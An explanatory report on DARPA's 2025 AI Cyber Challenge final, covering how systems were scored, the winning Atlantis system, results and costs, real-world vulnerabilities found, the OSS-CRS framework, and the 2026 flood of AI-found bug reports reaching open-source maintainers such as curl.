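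DARPA was slower to release some of its own material. Section 3.4 set a deadline for the teams but not for DARPA. The archive includes the contest's challenges, scoring software and SHERPA, a tool that writes the small programs a fuzzer needs to feed inputs into a project. On August 8, 2025, DARPA promised to release the contest's telemetry (records of what each system did during the final) within weeks, but in 2026 *SoK* still listed competition data as awaiting DARPA's official release.

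The rule also did not require a published system to work on anyone else's computers. Chin, Kim and colleagues found in *OSS-CRS* that all seven systems were largely unusable outside the teams that built them.

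## How well did the systems work, and can open-source projects use them?

In the 2025 AIxCC final, the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of 63 synthetic vulnerabilities and patched 43 of them. They also found at least 18 real-world vulnerabilities. The teams have since used their systems to find more flaws, but outsiders could hardly run the released versions because they depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. A framework called OSS-CRS removes much of that obstacle. By the time OSS-CRS joined OpenSSF in April 2026, though, people using various AI tools were sending some maintainers more valid reports than they could handle.

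### How the final tested a system

The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, according to *SoK*, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organizers scored 48 challenges based on 24 projects in C or Java. The largest project, the network analyzer Wireshark, has 4.9 million lines of code. A CRS had to search the whole project in 16 challenges, while in the other 32 it looked for flaws that one recent change had introduced or exposed.

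Each scored challenge came with one or more harnesses, small programs that pass an input to part of the project. DARPA's scoring guide defined a vulnerability as one that "enables a harness-reachable crash". To claim one, a CRS named a harness and submitted an input, and the organizers checked that the input reliably crashed the program. Crashes included stops by sanitizers, tools that halt a program when it does something forbidden, such as writing outside its memory. This definition let the organizers automate most of the judging, but maintainers use a different one. DARPA's definition leaves out any flaw that the harnesses cannot reach and counts some crashes that a project considers harmless. A few of the planted flaws were backdoors, but unlike the one in XZ Utils, they could cause a crash.

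One example comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In *AIxCC curl details*, its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg (2025), described a flaw in which new code copied a web header's value into a 64-byte space without checking that it would fit. A CRS could prove this flaw with a fake server response whose header was too long, then write a patch that checked the length.

The organizers applied each patch to the challenge's code, rebuilt the program and ran its functional tests. After the deadline, they tried every PoV for the flaw the patch was meant to fix, including their own and all seven teams'. If any of them still crashed the program, the patch earned nothing, so a patch that blocked only its own team's input would probably fail. In the semifinal, a team needed its own PoV before it could score for a patch. The organizers dropped that condition for the final because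 it had disadvantaged systems that were better at fixing flaws than finding them.

A CRS could earn points in four ways:

- up to 2 points for a PoV;
- up to 6 points for a patch;
- up to 1 point for judging whether a warning from a code-scanning tool was correct;
- up to 7 points for a "bundle" that correctly linked the PoV, patch and warning for one flaw, with an equal loss if a link was wrong.

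The first three lost value steadily, down to half at the deadline. DARPA then multiplied a team's points on each challenge by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. If a CRS sends a PoV and a working patch halfway through the allotted time, they earn 1.5 and 4.5 points, and bundling them adds half of their sum, for a total of 9. The team keeps about 8.4 points if half of its submissions were wrong, and about 3.1 if nine in ten were. The formula penalized some guessing only lightly, but Theori still lost 16.3 points and second place because of it.

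### Team Atlanta's system

Team Atlanta built Atlantis on the principle that combining several methods will catch flaws that any one would miss. Atlantis ran fuzzers on many processors at once. It also had language models write scripts that produced starting inputs in the right format, so the fuzzers wasted less time on inputs that a project would reject immediately. Another method was concolic execution, which records the conditions an input meets on its way through a program and uses them to solve for an input that would take a different path.

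Alongside the fuzzers, language models looked for suspicious code, tried to construct an input that reached it, and tried to turn that input into one that triggered the flaw. Atlantis passed their failed attempts to the fuzzers, which could alter an input that almost worked until it triggered the flaw. For repairs, Atlantis had eight patching agents and stopped when one produced a patch that passed its checks. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) reports that Team Atlanta had trained versions of Llama 7B, a small open model, specifically to analyze C code. *SoK* says the patching side used such a model to pick out relevant code.

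Atlantis scored 392.8 points, Trail of Bits came second with 219.4, and Theori came third with 210.7. *SoK* attributes most of the gap to reliability. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but almost stopped scoring partway through, probably because of a Wireshark challenge whose compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse, another finalist, ran out of memory on its main scheduling computer and afterward produced nothing but more than 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw. Even Atlantis scored nothing on the challenges from Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whose methods were best.

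### Results

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic vulnerabilities | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real-world vulnerabilities, by DARPA's count | 1 | 18 |

At the award ceremony, Carney said the final had 70 known vulnerabilities, which made the success rates 77% and 61% (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). After a review, DARPA corrected the count to 63. *SoK* also gives 63, but says this includes a few real flaws that the organizers came across while preparing the challenges.

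Teams patched 43 of the 63 vulnerabilities in the final, or 68%. DARPA's page mistakenly gives 68% as the share of identified vulnerabilities that they patched, which was 80%. That share was 68% in the semifinal, so most of the improvement was in finding vulnerabilities.

The planted flaws were not especially hard to find. Stenberg called the ones in curl "rather straight forward" and suspected that by October 2025 many tools could find them. He had heard that the organizers first considered putting old, genuine flaws back into the code, and he did not know why they hadn't done so for curl. The likely reason, given in *SoK*, is that the old flaws might have been in the language models' training data.

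*SoK* also measured how hard the flaws were to find and patch. Ordinary fuzzing, without language models, found 34 of the 63 flaws in runs of up to six hours per harness. Given a PoV, Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code, correctly patched 33, and a minimal patching agent taken from Atlantis patched 31. *SoK* estimates that a system that did only this, but reliably, would have finished in the top three.

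Language models still helped. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzing experiment missed. Many of these flaws either were in recent code changes, which a model could read to narrow its search, or needed input in a complicated format, such as a PDF containing a form. Ordinary fuzzing was particularly weak on Java, where it found 4 of 23 flaws.

The patches need more caution. In *SoK*'s experiments, experts judged 38% of Claude Code's patches and 46% of the minimal agent's to be wrong even though they had passed every automatic check. The rate was 16–21% among the more accurate finalists. One patch stopped a malicious archive from writing files outside its folder, but also changed how the program extracted harmless links. Others stopped an infinite loop after an arbitrary number of iterations.

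### What cost $152?

DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per "competition task" and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws. Carney's slides define the figure as the cost per "task success", which could be a PoV, a patch, a judgment of a warning or a bundle, so it is not the average cost of finding a flaw. The slides give total spending as $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. If DARPA divided that total by the number of successes to get $152, it counted about 2,360 successes.

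That is more than the number of submissions that could have scored. A team could score at most one PoV, one patch and one bundle for each flaw, plus one judgment for each of 13 warnings. Even if all seven teams had achieved this for every flaw, planted or real, the total would have been under 2,000. The count of successes probably includes repeated PoVs for the same flaw. Lacrosse's 1,200 could account for half of that count.

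Dividing $359,000 by the 54 synthetic vulnerabilities gives about $6,650 each, or about $5,000 if the 18 real-world ones are included. Those figures overstate a single team's cost per flaw, because seven teams were paying to find many of the same ones. A PoV earned 1 to 2 points and a patch 3 to 6, so the team totals on the slides' scoreboard imply roughly 270 to 540 scoring PoVs and patches, at about $700 to $1,300 each. On OpenSSF's podcast in February 2026, Carney put the computing cost at "tens to hundreds of dollars" per flaw found or patch produced, which seems too low unless he was counting repeats.

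### The real-world vulnerabilities

In the semifinal, the systems found one real-world flaw, in SQLite3. DARPA counted 18 in the final, 6 in C code and 12 in Java, and the teams produced 11 patches, all for Java. Some challenges contained no planted flaws and only tested whether the systems would find real ones. This probably explains why the contest's website listed a curl challenge with "0 vulnerabilities", which puzzled Stenberg.

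OSTIF had Ada Logics try to reproduce the suspected flaws before telling maintainers about them. Woeste reports that the firm confirmed 27 issues, while *SoK* counts 25 distinct vulnerabilities in ten projects, including 12 that the systems had patched. Neither source explains how its number relates to DARPA's 18. DARPA published its count on August 8, 2025, while disclosure was still under way, so later checking may have added more. The totals also depend on whether two similar crashes count as one flaw or two.

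The 27 bugs were reproducible, but not all were security problems. Apache POI's documentation warns users to expect any type of exception (a Java error that can stop a program) when it processes a document, so its maintainers would not treat such an error as a vulnerability, but the contest did. OSS-Fuzz had already found another of the bugs. Some had disappeared by the time Ada Logics tested them because the projects' code had changed. Woeste thinks this was partly because the teams had given their harnesses to the projects before anyone had checked the findings, and the harnesses found the same bugs again.

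Some reports to maintainers included a patch from a CRS. Woeste says that projects fixed some of the bugs but does not say how many they fixed or how many of the fixes used those patches. In October 2025 Stenberg was still waiting for details of some of the teams' scans of curl.

### Running the systems outside the contest

In March 2026, Chin and colleagues called the released systems "largely unusable", partly because the teams had built them for the contest's Microsoft Azure cloud, which the organizers had since shut down. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Each team had also written its own software for tasks such as tracking spending on language models, and it was hard to combine one team's fuzzer with another's patcher.

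"Unusable" is a little strong. The same paper lists standalone versions of three systems (Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain) and a guide to running a fourth, Artiphishell, locally. It also presents its own solution, OSS-CRS.

OSS-CRS runs other teams' systems and does not look for flaws itself. A user chooses one of the more than 1,000 projects set up for OSS-Fuzz and writes one configuration file that lists the systems to run and the processors, memory and language-model budget each may use. One command prepares the systems, a second compiles the project, and a third starts the search. The systems run in separate containers, but OSS-CRS passes inputs, PoVs and patches between them, so one system can try to repair a flaw that another has proved. To test a patch, OSS-CRS applies it to a saved copy of the compiled project, rebuilds the parts that changed, and runs the PoV and the project's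 tests again. When a system has spent its budget for language models, OSS-CRS refuses further requests. Without a limit, a run can cost more than $1,000 an hour.

Chin and colleagues adapted Atlantis to the framework and ran it on eight projects. It found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. Diecks (2026) announced in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that OpenSSF had accepted OSS-CRS as a project on April 2, 2026. By then Team Atlanta had used it to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including the programming language PHP. Woeste later reported that nine of these had fixes and that maintainers had confirmed eight more. OpenSSF also hosts FuzzingBrain, whose team found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Maintainers confirmed 43 of those and patched 36. An OpenSSF special interest group brings the teams together with anyone else who wants to work on such systems.

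DARPA's bonus money encouraged this work. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects by the time the bonus program ended in March 2026, and the government had paid out $830,000 of the $1.4 million available. The teams first had to change their systems, partly so that people could read the reports. Companies that run critical infrastructure were slower to take an interest, and Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them.

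In nearly all these cases, the teams that built the systems ran the searches and maintainers received the results. This is useful, but it is weaker evidence of adoption than if maintainers ran a CRS themselves.

### Maintainers' workload in 2026

General models have become strong competitors to the contest's systems. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (June 2026) described a project with OpenAI in which dozens of Trail of Bits engineers used models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber on open-source code. In the first week, they found hundreds of bugs and sent 64 proposed code changes and 51 bug reports to 19 projects. Trail of Bits called the models' output a "firehose" for already stretched maintainers.

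Chin and colleagues say that curl ended its bug bounty after AI-written reports of unconfirmed flaws overwhelmed its reviewers. A CRS would have helped with those reports, since it has to prove a flaw before reporting it. But by April 2026, most of the reports curl received were good. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, wrote that reports were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate, although many described ordinary bugs with no security impact. In what he called a "totally unscientific poll", more than twenty other projects told him they saw the same trend.

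In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg said that curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, and that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours. The project then stopped accepting vulnerability reports from July 1 to August 3, except under paid support contracts, according to ThreatCluster's *Curl Project Pauses Bug Reports Amid AI Submission Overload*. The problem continued after the break. In *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, Stenberg announced that the release planned for October 14 would fix 22 vulnerabilities. The team had brought the release forward because one of them was serious.

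AIxCC tried to address maintainers' overload by sending a patch with the bug report, which some maintainers want. In late 2025, the volunteers behind FFmpeg, a video tool, complained that very large companies were using AI to find flaws in hobbyists' code and expecting the hobbyists to fix them. ReversingLabs quotes them saying that Google should send patches. Carney said in February that a finalist team had reported suggesting a patch nearly identical to the one the maintainer adopted.

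Trail of Bits' *Issues found* has the broadest figures. It is a running tally for an initiative, probably Patch the Planet, that covers 70 codebases. Of 2,036 potential bugs reported, 466 had fixes that the projects had accepted and 213 had fixes awaiting a decision. The other 1,357, two-thirds of the total, had no accepted or pending fix. So projects accept many of the fixes, but the tally does not show how long maintainers spent on them or whether they would have spent longer without a patch.

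A correct patch probably saves time, because the maintainer does not have to write one. But the maintainer still has to review it, and Diecks reports that 20–40% of 630 AI-generated patches reviewed by hand passed all the automatic checks but were wrong. The maintainer also has to assess the flaw. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do excellent vulnerability reports* that the security team mainly asks whether a problem is real and how serious it is. A PoV helps answer the first question, but the Apache POI errors showed that a reproducible crash may not be a vulnerability. OpenSSF and OSTIF plan to have people check reports and patches before they reach maintainers, as Ada Logics did after the final. This spares maintainers some work, but somebody has to pay the reviewers.
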